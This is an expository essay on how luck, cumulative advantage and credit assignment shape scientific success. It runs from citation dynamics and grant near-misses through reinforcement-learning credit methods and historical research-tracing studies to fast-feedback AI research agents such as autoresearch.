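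The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse "For to every one that hath shall be given". Credit also brings money and good students, which can improve the scientist's later work. Merton's example was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. The person who just missed the last seat may be as talented as the person who got it, but doesn't receive the recognition that comes with membership.

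The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled the idea mathematically in 1976 and called the process cumulative advantage. In his model, the more citations a paper already has, the more likely new papers are to cite it. If that probability were strictly proportional to existing citations, an uncited paper would never be cited, so Price in effect gives every paper one extra citation to start with. *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014) points out that nothing in the model represents a paper's quality.

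### Two equal papers

A version with two papers shows how much luck can matter in this process. Papers A and B are equally good and start with one citation each. Each new citation goes to A or B with probability equal to that paper's share of the citations so far. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like repeatedly drawing a random ball from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and putting it back along with another of the same colour.

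The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. If A gets it, A has two of the three citations and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. The probability that A gets both new citations is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The probability that it gets neither is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each paper gets one.

After any number of new citations, all the possible totals are equally likely. Any particular order in which A receives k of n new citations has probability k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!, and there are n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that A receives k citations is 1 ÷ (n + 1), whatever the value of k. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time it ends up below a quarter or above three quarters, which means one paper has more than three times as many citations as the other. One time in ten, one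 paper has more than 19 times as many. If each citation were an independent coin toss, a three-to-one gap after 100 citations would occur less than once in a million tries.

The shares also become stable, so they look like a measure of quality. The probabilities are exactly the same as if each paper had a fixed appeal, drawn at random at the start. So nobody can tell from these two papers' citations whether the leader was better or luckier. The same problem arises with real citation data. Researchers often treat highly cited papers' tendency to gain more citations as evidence of cumulative advantage, but *Science of science* (2022) notes that citation counts could be just as unequal simply because some papers were always going to attract more citations.

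If A is better and starts with two citations to B's one, B will still finish ahead 25% of the time. If A starts with 20 and B with 10, B finishes ahead only about 3% of the time, so luck has the most influence when both counts are small.

### What happens when attention changes by chance

Ideally, we would separate quality from luck by running history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants chose without knowing others' choices. The experiment randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

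Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects grew when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among the independent listeners, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants in which the website showed false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

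Scientists have more reason to judge a paper carefully than a teenager has to judge a free song, but they have to find the paper first. *The Importance of Being First* (Dietrich, 2007) found that astrophysics papers near the top of the daily list of new papers on the preprint server arXiv received significantly more citations than those further down. The site listed papers roughly in the order they arrived after a 4 p.m. deadline, so authors could partly control their position. If authors hurried to submit their best work right after the deadline, position would be confounded with quality.

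Haque and Ginsparg (2009) used submission times to separate the two explanations. Astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down. The advantage was 44% for papers that reached first place by accident because their authors submitted later on a slow day. This accidental advantage was 38% in one area of high-energy physics and 71% in another. The citations came over several years, although each list lasted only a day. *Last but not Least* (2010) reports that papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, probably because some people read it from the bottom up.

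Experiments on social media have mostly found much smaller effects. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven scientists with an average of about 15,000 followers each shared 110 randomly chosen papers on Twitter and compared them with 440 others from the same journals and months. In the journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the first day. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, differences that could easily be due to chance.

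*Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 177 neurosurgery papers. After 4.5 years, papers the journal had posted about averaged 12.8 citations, compared with 16.5 for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 43% fewer citations to 5% more, so a single post probably did little to help.

Some trials of promoting papers have reported gains, but most are hard to interpret. In one, the journals also made the promoted papers free to read for a day. In another, papers tweeted by a group of accounts gained 3.1 citations in a year and the others gained 0.7, but an outside reanalysis found no benefit. The trial's authors stood by their result. The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing, complained that neither they nor the journal would explain serious omissions in the paper.

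Machine learning papers seem to benefit more from being shared, although the evidence isn't from an experiment. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared by two popular accounts on X, formerly Twitter. They matched each paper with others from the same conference and year on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors. The median paper shared by one account had 24 citations, compared with 14 for its matches. For the other account, the figures were 31 and 12. Where reviewers' scores were available, they were similar for the two groups, but scores predict influence so weakly that this is only weak evidence that the papers were equally good. The account holders may be good at spotting papers that people will cite. Their followers may also include more of the researchers who might cite a paper; each of the experimental tweets by Branch and colleagues led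 to only about 18 clicks.

### Prizes, narrow wins and near misses

Prizes change a scientist's reputation without changing the papers they have already written. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, used this to study biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment with a large research budget. They paired papers these scientists had written before the appointment with papers by other accomplished scientists. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year and had been cited at nearly the same rate before the appointment.

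Overall, the appointment had a small effect on these papers. Those published two or more years before it gained little, while those from the year before received 24 extra citations over the next ten years, when comparable papers averaged 68. The boost was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on novel topics. Readers seem to rely on reputation most when quality is hard to judge. Reputation may therefore distort citations most for the unusual work whose value a learner most needs to know.

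Luck has a much larger effect on funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranks applicants and supports everyone above a cut-off, so applicants just above and just below it are almost equally good. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more, excluding the initial €250,000 grant, and they were more likely to become full professors. Yet there was no jump in publications or citations at the cut-off, so the grant had not measurably improved their research.

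Some of the gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and the same share of applicants had succeeded, about 15% of the losers would have won the grant instead of 10%. A near miss is almost no evidence that a proposal was worse than one that narrowly won, but applicants may treat it as a judgment of their ability. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

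Failing to win a grant early in their careers drove some scientists out but seems to have helped others. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health with 561 who narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's records by more than 10 percentage points. But among those who remained, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers over the next five years reached the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. The near-miss group received about $290,000 less per person from the agency.

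The loss of weaker researchers after the setback probably does not fully explain why the near-miss group did better. To test this explanation, the authors discarded narrow winners who had many publications but few highly cited ones, until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near-miss group still did better, even though this comparison favours the winners. New collaborators, topics or employers could not account for the difference either. The remaining possibilities, such as extra effort, are harder to measure.

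### What a career's record says about skill

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, measured each paper by its citations after ten years and found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of papers they publish. For example, the physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had made him retire. The rule applies to the order of papers, not to age. Most scientists still publish their most-cited paper within about 20 years of their first, because of how many papers they write each year.

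Pure chance could not explain why some people's papers do better on average. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

impact = Q × p

where Q is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a career, and p is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of Q is 0.21 and the variance of p is 0.93. Differences between people therefore account for about 18% of the variation in impact, and luck accounts for the rest.

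Suppose one researcher's Q is a standard deviation above the average and another's is a standard deviation below. The first researcher's typical paper will receive about 2.5 times as many citations. If we compare one paper from each, the first researcher's will still have fewer citations about a quarter of the time. If we compare ten papers from each, the first researcher's average log citations will be higher about 98% of the time. A body of work can therefore be quite good evidence of Q, even though a single hit is poor evidence of skill.

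It is unclear whether Q reflects research taste, because the model cannot distinguish taste from execution. Sinatra and colleagues describe scientists as picking projects at random and then improving them by a factor of Q, which would leave no room for taste in choosing problems. But a scientist who always picked projects with 50% more potential would have the same citation record as one who picked at random and did the work 50% better.

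A constant Q is evidence that scientists' taste doesn't improve with experience. Suppose a scientist writes 50 papers, and experience raises Q by a quarter for the last 25. With the amount of luck in the model, the best paper would then fall in the second half of about 64% of such careers, instead of 50%. A study of thousands of careers should detect that difference. Still, scientists could be learning while something else, such as more time spent on administration, holds their results back. A student's first papers may also benefit from a supervisor's taste, which would hide the student's improvement.

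Later work supports parts of this model. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same random timing in artistic careers. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found that the timing is nearly random for open-source developers, with a slight tendency for the biggest success to come early. It measured impact by how many other packages came to depend on a developer's work.

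They also asked whether a person's successes resemble each other because of a permanent factor or because one success helps the next for a while. A permanent factor should make projects far apart in a career as similar as neighbouring ones, while a temporary boost should make similarity fade as projects get further apart. In their main analysis, the permanent factor explained only about a fifth of the similarity. If scientific careers work the same way, part of what looks like a stable Q could be temporary advantage.

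Even if Q is permanent, it may not be talent. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that the equations would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, also objects to treating Q as ability. Studies of repeated misprints suggest that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers' reference lists, and *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model of random copying could explain why some scientists have so many highly cited papers. Talent may still contribute, but to test this we would need to see whether researchers keep their advantage when their laboratory, reputation and topic change.

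### Why the biggest winners can be poor models

People often try to acquire taste by studying successful researchers. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, warned in 2003 that studying successes makes risky practices look better than they are, because managers study companies that survived and rarely see the ones that did the same things and went bankrupt.

Suppose 1,000 researchers make bold bets and another 1,000 choose safer projects. Of the bold group, 50 become famous and the other 950 produce nothing and leave. Of the safe group, 10 become famous and 990 do useful work. A student who interviews all 60 famous researchers will find that five in six made bold bets. But if a famous result is worth 100 points and a useful one 10, the bold researchers averaged 5 points each and the safe ones 10.9. A field may still want some people to make bold bets, especially if famous results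 are worth more than this, but the student can't learn from the interviews how often those bets fail, because the 950 who left weren't interviewed.

Unpublished failures create the same problem for individual ideas. If 20 laboratories test an idea that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about one of them should get an encouraging result. If only that laboratory publishes, it will look to readers as if the idea was tried once and worked.

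In 2012, Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the most successful people can be less skilled, on average, than people who did slightly less well. This happens when extreme success is a sign that someone was in a situation where one lucky success made the next more likely.

Two hypothetical fields each have 1,000 researchers, half of them skilled, and every researcher completes ten projects. In the steady field, projects are independent, and skilled researchers succeed 70% of the time and the others 30%. In the snowball field, researchers who succeed on their first project get the money and students that guarantee success on the other nine, while those who fail the first also fail at the rest. Skilled researchers have a 60% chance of succeeding on that first project, and the others have a 50% chance.

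| Record | Skilled | Less skilled | Share skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successes in 10 | 314 | 250 | 56% |
| 8 successes in 10 | 117 | 1 | 99% |

Nearly all the perfect records come from the snowball field, where skill hardly matters, so someone looking for a mentor would do much better to choose a researcher with eight successes. Real fields are less extreme, and where luck does not compound, the best record is still the best sign of skill. But citations, grants and reputation all seem to compound to some extent, so a student should be cautious about copying the most famous person in the field. It would help to know whether that person's success came from many separate projects or from one early result that attracted support for all the others.

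### What more data can fix

When luck is independent from one project to the next, collecting more projects works well, as the comparison of ten papers per researcher shows. With cumulative advantage, whether more data helps depends on the kind of data. In the urn where the better paper starts with two citations and the other with one, the better paper finishes ahead 75% of the time, and waiting for another million citations will not improve on that. But if we could watch separate pairs, each with its own luck, about 21 would be enough to show that the better paper tends to finish ahead, by the same statistical conventions as in the earlier examples.

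Those pairs have to be independent. If one famous person wrote all 21 of the better-placed papers, their reputation might explain the whole difference. Adding other authors would help, unless the famous authors all favoured the same kind of topic. Fame would then be confounded with topic, and a larger sample would not fix that. Comparisons like the one between narrow winners and near misses avoid this problem because chance largely decided who received the advantage.

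To find unpublished failures, a learner needs a list of projects compiled before anyone knew the results, such as a funder's record of every proposal it supported. A larger set of published papers would still leave these failures out. Medicine has made progress on this problem by asking researchers to register clinical trials before they begin.

Some of the luck can also be reduced at its source. Haque and Ginsparg suggested that arXiv reconsider how it organises its listings. If it showed each reader the day's papers in a different random order, no paper would be first for everybody, and papers would no longer gain years of extra citations because of when they happened to be submitted.

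## Assigning credit across years of research

A ten-year research programme contains thousands of choices. Even when luck explains little of the result, the people involved may not know which choices led to it. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described it in 1961 using games such as chess, where a player makes a vast number of decisions but learns only whether they won or lost. Minsky thought that dividing the credit equally among the decisions would work only for easy problems.

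*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit assignment as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Research has the same structure, with a longer delay between action and outcome.

### How reinforcement learning handles delay

In reinforcement learning, the return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, often with later rewards counting slightly less. The value of an action is the average return it leads to. The most direct way to estimate this value is to average the returns from many completed attempts. This eventually gives the right answer, but the estimates are noisy because each return also includes the effects of everything that happened after the action.

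Temporal difference learning updates the estimates at every step instead of waiting for the end:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward just received + estimate for the next stage − old estimate)

The learning rate α determines how far each estimate moves. A chess player makes a similar update when they notice midway through a game that their last move worsened their position. They can learn from this before the game ends, if they judge the new position correctly.

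A beginner's judgments are wrong and take time to correct. Suppose a task has 20 stages and always ends with a reward of 1, every estimate starts at 0, and α is 0.1. The first attempt changes only the estimate for the last stage, which rises to 0.1. The second attempt raises the estimate for the second-to-last stage to 0.01. The estimate for the first stage stays at 0 for 19 attempts and takes about 200 to reach half its correct value, even though every attempt succeeds. Faster variants update several earlier stages at once.

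*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed moving the reward to earlier steps. They trained a neural network on completed attempts to predict the final return at every step, then rewarded each step by the change in the prediction. For example, suppose the network gives a drug programme a 10% chance of success at the start. The forecast rises to 40% when the team picks a better target, falls to 30% after a weak animal study, and reaches 100% when the drug succeeds in its final trial. Picking the target gets a reward of 30 percentage points, the animal study loses 10, and the final trial gets 70.

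The redistributed rewards add up to the original return, so the best strategy stays the same. On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, the method learned much faster than the alternatives, and its advantage grew with the delay. Its final scores were higher than a standard method's in 29 of 52 Atari games and lower in the other 23. The gains were clearest in games where the reward comes late. Later methods divide the return differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads it evenly over all the steps.

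These methods work in video games because an agent can play as often as it needs to. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used 200 million frames of each game. The network that redistributes the reward also has to learn from final outcomes, so it can't make up for a shortage of them in a field that has produced only a few dozen.

Other methods try to separate an action's effect from luck. One that Pignatelli and colleagues describe looks back from the outcome and asks whether the action was more common than usual among attempts that ended that way:

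credit = (1 − P(action) ÷ P(action, given the outcome)) × return

If a laboratory starts half its projects with a pilot study, and three quarters of its successful projects started with one, the pilot study gets credit for 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or a third, of the return from a success. If pilot studies are as common among successful projects as among all projects, they get no credit. This is still a correlation, because the laboratory may run pilot studies mainly on its best ideas. Pignatelli and colleagues note that a measure of causal influence would be more reliable but much harder to learn from experience.

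### What a measure of each stage would save

A research programme could learn much faster if someone could measure the value of each stage directly. Suppose a programme has 20 stages, each of which adds an independent contribution with a standard deviation of 1 to the final result. At one stage the team chooses between two options, and the better option raises that stage's contribution by 1. With the same significance level and power as in the earlier examples, the number of programmes needed for each option is

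n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × variance ÷ difference²

The final result has a variance of 20, so a learner who sees only final results needs about 314 programmes for each option. A learner who can measure the stage's own contribution, which has a variance of 1, needs about 16. A funder comparing two options and completing ten programmes a year would need 63 years to learn from final results and just over three to learn from the stage.

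The measure doesn't have to be precise. If it adds random error with a standard deviation of 3, the variance is 10 and the learner needs about 157 programmes for each option, which is still half as many as before. Bias is much more harmful. Suppose the measure undervalues the better option by 1.5 because that option looks unpromising at first. The better option will then appear worse by 0.5, and after about 63 programmes for each option the learner will probably have statistically significant evidence for the wrong choice.

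Nobody has a correct measure of what a stage of research contributes. Early citations and reviewers' scores could serve as measures, but they have the weaknesses described in earlier sections. The stages' contributions also may not sum to the project's total value. If a missile needs both a new fuel and a new guidance system, removing either one destroys its whole value, so crediting each with the value lost without it would count the missile's value twice.

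### Tracing successes back to research

Several large studies have tried to assign credit in real research by starting with a success and working backwards. In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know whether its research had been worthwhile. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists studied 20 weapons systems and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. They identified the science and technology in each system that its predecessor lacked and traced it back to 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and went back only to 1945.

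About 9% of the events came from research and the rest from development and engineering. A 1967 summary by two of the project's leaders attributed only 0.3% of events to undirected science, meaning research aimed at knowledge rather than at a particular need.

In 1968, TRACES, a study sponsored by the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that kind of research, reached the opposite conclusion. The study traced five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, with no fixed limit on how far back it could go. It classified about 70% of the key events as "non-mission" research, 20% as mission-oriented research and 10% as development.

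In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of ten advances in heart and lung medicine. With the help of consultants, they selected 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. About 41% of the articles reported work that had no clinical aim at the time. They classified a larger share, 62%, as basic research because they counted any study of how a body or a drug works, even if the researchers were trying to treat a disease.

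| Study | Successes traced | How far back | Share credited to basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | To 1945 | 0.3% (undirected science) |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | No fixed limit | 70% (non-mission research) |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 62% (studies of mechanisms) or 41% (no clinical aim) |

The length of the look-back window explains part of the disagreement. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. We estimate that, of every 100 events, a 20-year limit would have left 21 non-mission events, about 12 mission-oriented ones and at most 10 from development. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about half.

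Half is still far more than 0.3%, so most of the gap must come from other differences. One was the choice of successes, since an improved missile may need less new science than the first contraceptive pill. Another was the definition of an event. The Hindsight teams credited only what was new since the previous system, so they gave no credit to older science that both systems used, such as Maxwell's equations. That is a reasonable way to find out what recent work added, but it reveals little about the value of basic research as a whole. The TRACES teams each classified their own events without detailed common rules, so they may have counted as non-mission some work that the Hindsight teams would have called directed.

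All three headline figures also give every event equal weight, so the transistor counts as much as a small improvement in a fuel. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed Hindsight, acknowledged in the final report that basic science had comparatively great value in the few cases where it contributed directly.

Each government study favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for. This shows how much room there was for judgment, though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's work and concluded that the original method was not repeatable. They used citations to trace advances in newborn care and classified only 2% to 21% of the underlying research as basic.

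Isenson's team had also hoped to calculate the value that each dollar of research produced, but never managed it. More than 80% of the events had contributed to more than one weapons system, so the team would have had to divide each event's cost among those systems. A system's value also came from the way its advances worked together, which made it hard to say how much any one advance was worth.

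### Why successes alone can't show which choices were good

Isenson pointed out that Hindsight covered only successes. Project Hindsight Revisited, a set of studies that Chait, Lyons and colleagues carried out between 2004 and 2006, also covered only successes. It traced a tank, a helicopter and two missiles that had all reached full production. Like interviews with famous researchers, such studies can't show how often a kind of project fails.

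The credit formula above avoids this mistake because it accounts for how common each choice was. If 70% of a field's advances began with basic research, but 91% of all its projects were basic, the credit for choosing basic research is negative.

Hindsight made one such comparison. The Defense Department paid for roughly 60% of the research in the relevant areas between 1945 and 1963, but it supported 95% of the knowledge used in the weapons, directly or indirectly. The difference isn't surprising, since the department chose much of its research with weapons in mind and the other funders mostly did not.

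Evaluators also have to decide how long to wait before judging a project. According to the Hindsight report, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a system under development, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. Someone who judged every project after ten years would credit much of the directed research but none of the slower projects, regardless of their value.

A single figure for the usual delay is not much help. People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 studies of such delays in 2011 and found that three had estimated 17 years but measured different parts of the process. A study might measure from a discovery or from a published trial, and it might measure to a guideline or to widespread use. An average also leaves out how much the delay varies, which a learner would need to know before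 deciding that a project had failed.

### Failed projects and untested alternatives

A project can fail at its own goal and still produce something others need. In 1964 the chemist Jerome Horwitz made the compound AZT as a possible cancer drug, but it didn't work. Two decades later researchers found that it acted against HIV, and in 1987 it became the first drug approved to treat the infection. A record of cancer projects would list AZT as a failure, even though someone tracing HIV treatments back to their origins would count it as a key event.

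A young chemist can't learn from either record whether Horwitz chose well. HIV was unknown in 1964, so AZT, like the gallium nitride paper, became valuable because of later events. There may be a more general lesson, such as that failed compounds are worth publishing, but one case can't establish it.

Failures can be valuable even if nothing is built on them. If one laboratory spends a year showing that an idea doesn't work, and nine others would each have spent a year on it, the failure has saved nine years of work. Tracing credit backwards from successes will miss this contribution, because the nine laboratories worked on other things instead.

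To know how much a choice contributed, we also have to compare its result with what would have happened otherwise. A project that produced a useful method was a poor choice if the rejected alternative would have produced a cure. A famous discovery may also have contributed less than it seems to. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had worked on something else, the world would probably have had a telephone at about the same time. Someone who gives Bell's choice of problem full credit for the telephone will conclude that it is wise to work on a problem others are close to solving.

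A research group can't return to 2015 with the same staff and money and pick another topic, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move. It can compare itself with a rival that picked the other topic, but the rival may have had better equipment or more talented people.

### Credit for single steps in AI research agents

AI agents can repeat short research tasks, which makes credit assignment more practical. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers. They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers and used 242 of them for training. For each task, the agent received a paper with one figure removed. It had at most an hour, part of one graphics processor, and a stronger AI model to write its code. It usually had to design a smaller version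 of the original experiment.

Another AI model acted as the judge. It had a scoring guide for each task, and scored five aspects of the work:

- how closely the new figure matched the original
- how well the results supported the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tested what the paper described
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent acted honestly and followed instructions

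The average was the reward for the whole attempt. The agent tried each task eight times, and training encouraged the attempts that scored better than the others.

Ordinarily, training reinforces every turn in a good attempt equally, including the mistakes. Falck and colleagues therefore also asked the judge to give each turn a weight for how much it mattered, and multiplied the reinforcement by that weight. If an attempt scores 0.2 above the average of the others, a turn with a weight of 3 gets a reinforcement of 0.6, and a turn with a weight of 0.5 gets 0.1.

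When Falck and colleagues removed these weights late in training, the agent's performance collapsed after about 50 training steps, whereas with the weights it kept improving. This is good evidence that the weights stabilised training at that stage, after 490 steps with equal credit, but weaker evidence that they identified the right turns. Falck and colleagues also cite another team that reported negative results with a somewhat different form of turn-level weights from an AI judge.

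The judge gave most credit to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt, and to those where the agent handed work to the coding model. This seems plausible, since important decisions often come early. But the weights are estimates the judge made after seeing the whole attempt and the original figure, and nobody tested them by changing a heavily weighted turn and rerunning the rest to see whether the result got worse.

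Human experts only partly supported the judge's overall scores. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, the judge's rankings correlated with those of human experts at 0.19. Two experts agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.30. The judge's repeated rankings correlated at 0.66, so it was more consistent than the experts, though not necessarily more accurate. The experts ranked whole attempts and did not assess the weights of individual turns.

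The weights also can't reward a good step in a bad attempt. They are never negative, so if an attempt scores below average, training discourages every turn with a nonzero weight. If a failed attempt contains an excellent idea, the judge can at best give it a weight near zero, so that the agent learns almost nothing from it. Failed research projects present the same problem on a larger scale.

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. The rewards measure how well an agent with limited time and equipment tests a claim that someone else chose. This takes a good deal of tactical taste but almost no strategic taste, because the agent never decides which paper deserves the effort, and the researchers had picked papers that were already well known.

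Short tasks would allow a stricter test of the judge's weights. Researchers could save the agent's workspace just before a decision and run many continuations from each option. In the 20-stage example, restarting just before stage 16 removes the luck of the first 15 stages, so each option would need about 79 continuations instead of 314. The 158 continuations would take about 40 hours of the agent's time if the whole task takes an hour, and nearly 200 years if it is a five-year research programme.

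## How fast and how informative feedback is in machine learning research

Small training runs let machine learning researchers repeat an experiment far more often than most scientists can. In the earlier example, a researcher needed 1,372 projects, or more than 450 years, to tell a 10% success rate from a 15% one. If each project were a five-minute training run, the comparison would take less than five days.

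A numerical score also gives more information per run than a result of success or failure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that continuous scores reveal differences between models with fewer observations. Suppose a change to the training code improves the score by one standard deviation across identical runs. A researcher needs about 16 runs with the change and 16 without it to detect the improvement, by the same statistical conventions as before. All 32 runs together take under three hours.

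If experience can teach research taste anywhere, it should do so here. How much it teaches depends on what the runs measure.

### Why results come quickly

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes the field's speed to "frictionless reproducibility". He writes that machine learning researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in public challenges where one number measures success. Someone who hears of a new result can start running the experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes.

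Progress is slower where shared data, shared code or a common challenge is missing. Clinical researchers often can't share patients' records, so outsiders can't build on their results. In Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations, competitors shared data and a score but mostly not their code, so they could see who was winning but not how. Without a challenge, researchers who share data and code can rerun each other's analyses but have no common measure of improvement.

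Donoho thinks other sciences can adopt the same practices, and some chemists have already run a contest of this kind for processing nuclear magnetic resonance signals. In the title of one of the 16 replies listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), Juliana Freire questions whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that it is easier to train AI on tasks whose solutions are easier to check. He lists five conditions that make checking easy. The table applies them to a small training run and to the choice of a research direction.

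| Wei's condition | Lowering a small model's loss | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, a lower loss | Often not |
| Checking takes seconds | Minutes | Years |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes, with more processors | A few, since each needs a team |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, for this model and this text | Weakly, if the check is early citations or reviewers' scores |
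| Solutions can be ranked on a scale | Yes | Roughly |

Wei calls the fourth condition "low noise", but it rules out bias as well as random variation.

Wei also thinks that faster iteration explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. The next table compares typical waiting times. The biological figures come from Malina's *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, and the two-hour training run comes from the public *Leaderboard* of nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply.

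| Experiment | Time to a result | Possible in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Very small training run | 5 minutes | About 105,000 |
| Training a model to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 | About 2 hours | About 4,400 |
| Adding a gene to bacteria | A few days | About 100 |
| More interesting biology experiment | At least a week | At most 52 |
| Mouse experiment on a small budget | At least 2 to 4 weeks | At most 13 to 26 |
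| SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure treatment | Nearly 5 years | 0.2 |
| Finding the Higgs boson with the Large Hadron Collider | Nearly 18 years | 0.06 |

The blood pressure trial SPRINT began enrolling patients in November 2010 and stopped early in August 2015 because the benefit was clear. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson nearly 18 years later, in July 2012. They have also run many shorter analyses on the collider's data, so they do not wait that long for every result.

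Failures are also easier to diagnose on a computer. Malina points out that when a cell culture doesn't grow, the cause could be a badly prepared medium, a small temperature difference in the incubator or vibration from building work next door. Each round of tests takes days and may rule out only one cause, whereas a programmer can start checking explanations within minutes.

But SPRINT measured almost exactly what doctors wanted to know, which was whether more intensive treatment prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Researchers learn something much narrower from a five-minute training run.

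### 700 experiments in two days

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent run machine learning experiments on its own. A person writes the agent's instructions. The agent edits one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model and its training code, and then trains the model for five minutes. Code that the agent may not change measures the validation loss, which is lower when the model better predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls and discards it otherwise, then tries another.

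*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. At five minutes each, 700 runs in sequence would take 58 hours, so Karpathy's own version may have run some in parallel or made them shorter. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments.

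Each experiment tested only whether a further change, added to those kept so far, helped this small model predict this kind of text after five minutes of training on this hardware. A change that slows learning at first but gives better results after an hour would fail the test, as would one that helps only in combination with another change the agent hasn't made yet.

Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This test measured the combined effect of the changes on a deeper model, so it couldn't show which of them were responsible. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run similar searches, removed components one at a time from the code its agents had built up and found that some had been making the results worse.

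Karpathy's agent mostly found things that people had overlooked. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that it found a missing multiplier, which had left the model's attention too diffuse, and a component that lacked regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting. Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automatically searching for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods he had in mind were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments.

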